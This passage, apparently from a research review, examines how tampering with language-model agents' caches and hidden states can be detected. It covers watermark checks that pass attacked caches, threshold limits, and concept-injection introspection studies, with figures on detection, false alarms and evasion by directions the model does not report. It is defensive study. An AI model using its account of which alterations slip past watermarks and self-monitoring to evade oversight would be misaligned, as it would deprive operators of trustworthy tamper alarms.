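| DiffMean in keys and values, strength 2 | 0.302 | 1.4% |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.296 | 93.0% |

All of these average scores are well above 0.01, so the check would accept caches that had ruined the agents' answers. The paper reports 100% detection for these attacks, but it counts a cache as detected when the watermark is still present. That would be the right measure for a watermark that has to survive removal, but for a tampering alarm the same figure is the share of altered caches it misses.

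Raising the threshold would catch the heavy noise but not every damaging attack. DiffMean at strength 2 reduced accuracy to 1.4%, yet the attacked caches' average score, 0.302, is well within the normal range for genuine caches. Harmless rounding lowers the average further, to 0.296, so any threshold that rejects typical caches from this attack also rejects typical rounded ones.

The paper also reports that per-layer scores flagged all 17 layers that an attacker had altered and none of the other 19. But that test compared each altered cache with its clean original, which a receiver doesn't have.

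The watermark is more convincing as evidence of where a cache came from. When Beheshti and Xu tied the key to the question, only 1 of 500 caches copied from another question passed. The watermark can also expose an agent that discards its input and invents new content. Later agents add to the cache without rewriting earlier entries, so the first agent's watermark should remain at the end of the chain. When the second agent discarded its input, the first agent's watermark passed in only 3 of 500 cases. An authentication code over the first agent's entries should allow the same check.

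Neither method detects a compromised agent that keeps its input, uses its own key and adds malicious content. Beheshti and Xu acknowledge this limit.

### Can a model notice a change to its own states?

Even if the sender is compromised, the receiving model might detect a problem. Researchers test this by injecting a concept. They take the hidden state for a word such as "origami", subtract the average hidden state for unrelated words, and add the resulting vector to the model's hidden states. Then they ask the model whether it detects anything.

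Asking a model whether its hidden states have been altered can give misleading results, because the alteration may also make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and corrected for the model's usual preference for "no". At the first layer, apparent detection accuracy rose from 59.5% for a vector of length 1 to 97.3% for one of length 5. But the injections also moved the model towards "yes" on control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At length 5, the score for "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.19 for the detection question and 3.22 for the control questions.

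*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about yes-or-no detection, reporting that the ability is robust across several settings and difficult to explain as a general bias towards "yes". It found that an injected concept activates features in the next few layers, which suppress later features that otherwise produce a default "no". The paper notes that the setting is highly artificial. The difference in results may depend on the model, since Hahami and colleagues suggest that the ability might require a larger model than theirs.

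Asking the model where the injection happened avoids the bias. Hahami and colleagues showed the model ten sentences and injected a concept into one of them. When they injected a vector of length 5 at the third layer, the model named the right sentence 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected vectors of length 3 and 7 into two sentences, it identified the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A larger difference in strength made the comparison easier.

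The model lost both abilities when the injection was in later layers. It needs many layers to turn the disturbance into an answer, and the disturbance fades along the way. The prompt in the ten-sentence test also included the information that an injection had occurred, so the test can't measure a false alarm rate.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a "none" option in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. Their prompts list ten words, and the model must name the one whose hidden state they altered, or answer "none" if they altered none of them. The table gives the results for prompts that number the words in order. Injection size is relative to the length of the original hidden state.

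| Model | Injection size | Correct position | False alarms | Correct, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3 times | 48% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 times | 72% | 30% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 times | 84% | 7% | 0% |

The models did much better than guessing, but the test conditions favoured them. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave the highest accuracy, and kept the 300 concepts that each model located best. On a sample of concepts that the models located poorly, accuracy was 2% to 21%. The false alarm rates come from only 30 clean prompts and vary with the labels. When the digits were in random order, Llama raised a false alarm on 87% of clean prompts.

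The injections were also very large. Adding a vector three times as long as the hidden state, at right angles to it, makes the result 3.2 times as long as the original, which a simple length check would detect. Zou and colleagues selected one injection strength per model and did not report how accuracy changes as the injection shrinks towards a normal size.

The models did not detect random vectors of the same length, and reported a position about as often as they did on clean prompts. The models therefore respond to particular directions, so combining them with a magnitude filter, which responds only to size, could catch more kinds of tampering. An attacker could still look for a change of normal size in a direction that the model doesn't report.

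### Training a model to detect injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injected concepts and tested them on 121 concepts absent from the training. Without this training, the models detected at most 8.1% of injections. Afterwards, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the models raised a false alarm in the main test, but Gemma 2 9B had a false alarm rate of 4% to 6% in a test that varied the position of the injection.

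Gemma detected none of the injections at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. Fonseca Rivera and Africa had predicted a sharp rise in detection using a Gaussian model like the one behind the limit for small shifts.

They also tested vectors that other methods had produced for the same concepts, scaled to the same length. Cosine similarity measures how closely each vector's direction matches that of the vectors used in training, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

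| Method of computing the vector | Cosine similarity | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference between cluster centres | 0.91 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The models had learned to recognise a family of directions rather than tampering in general. Their failure to report random directions was partly intended, because the training included random vectors that they had to ignore. But they also missed vectors from principal component analysis, which the training had not taught them to ignore.

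Most of these experiments alter hidden states while the model processes the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) comes closer to cache tampering. It injects a concept into the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while the model builds the cache for the first part of a conversation. It then removes the injection and asks the model whether it noticed one, so any evidence must come from the altered cache. According to Fonseca Rivera and Africa, the study found signs of detection inside the network that the final layers suppress. Models not trained to detect tampering may therefore contain more evidence of it than their answers show.

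Detecting an injection did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors that pushed five models towards wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave the intended wrong answer more often after being trained to detect injections. The rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% for Gemma and from 24.2% to 28.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Part of the increase arises because strong injections often made the original models produce nonsense, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also suggest that the signal behind a model's report of an injection doesn't feed back into the rest of its computation to counteract the injection.

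An operator could still treat the model's report as an alarm and discard the answer, but the training makes the model worse even when nobody tampers with it. Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the fine-tuning at 70% strength brought accuracy back up to 66.5% but lowered detection from 95% to 77%. The training also weakened safety behaviour. Without any injection, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1%.
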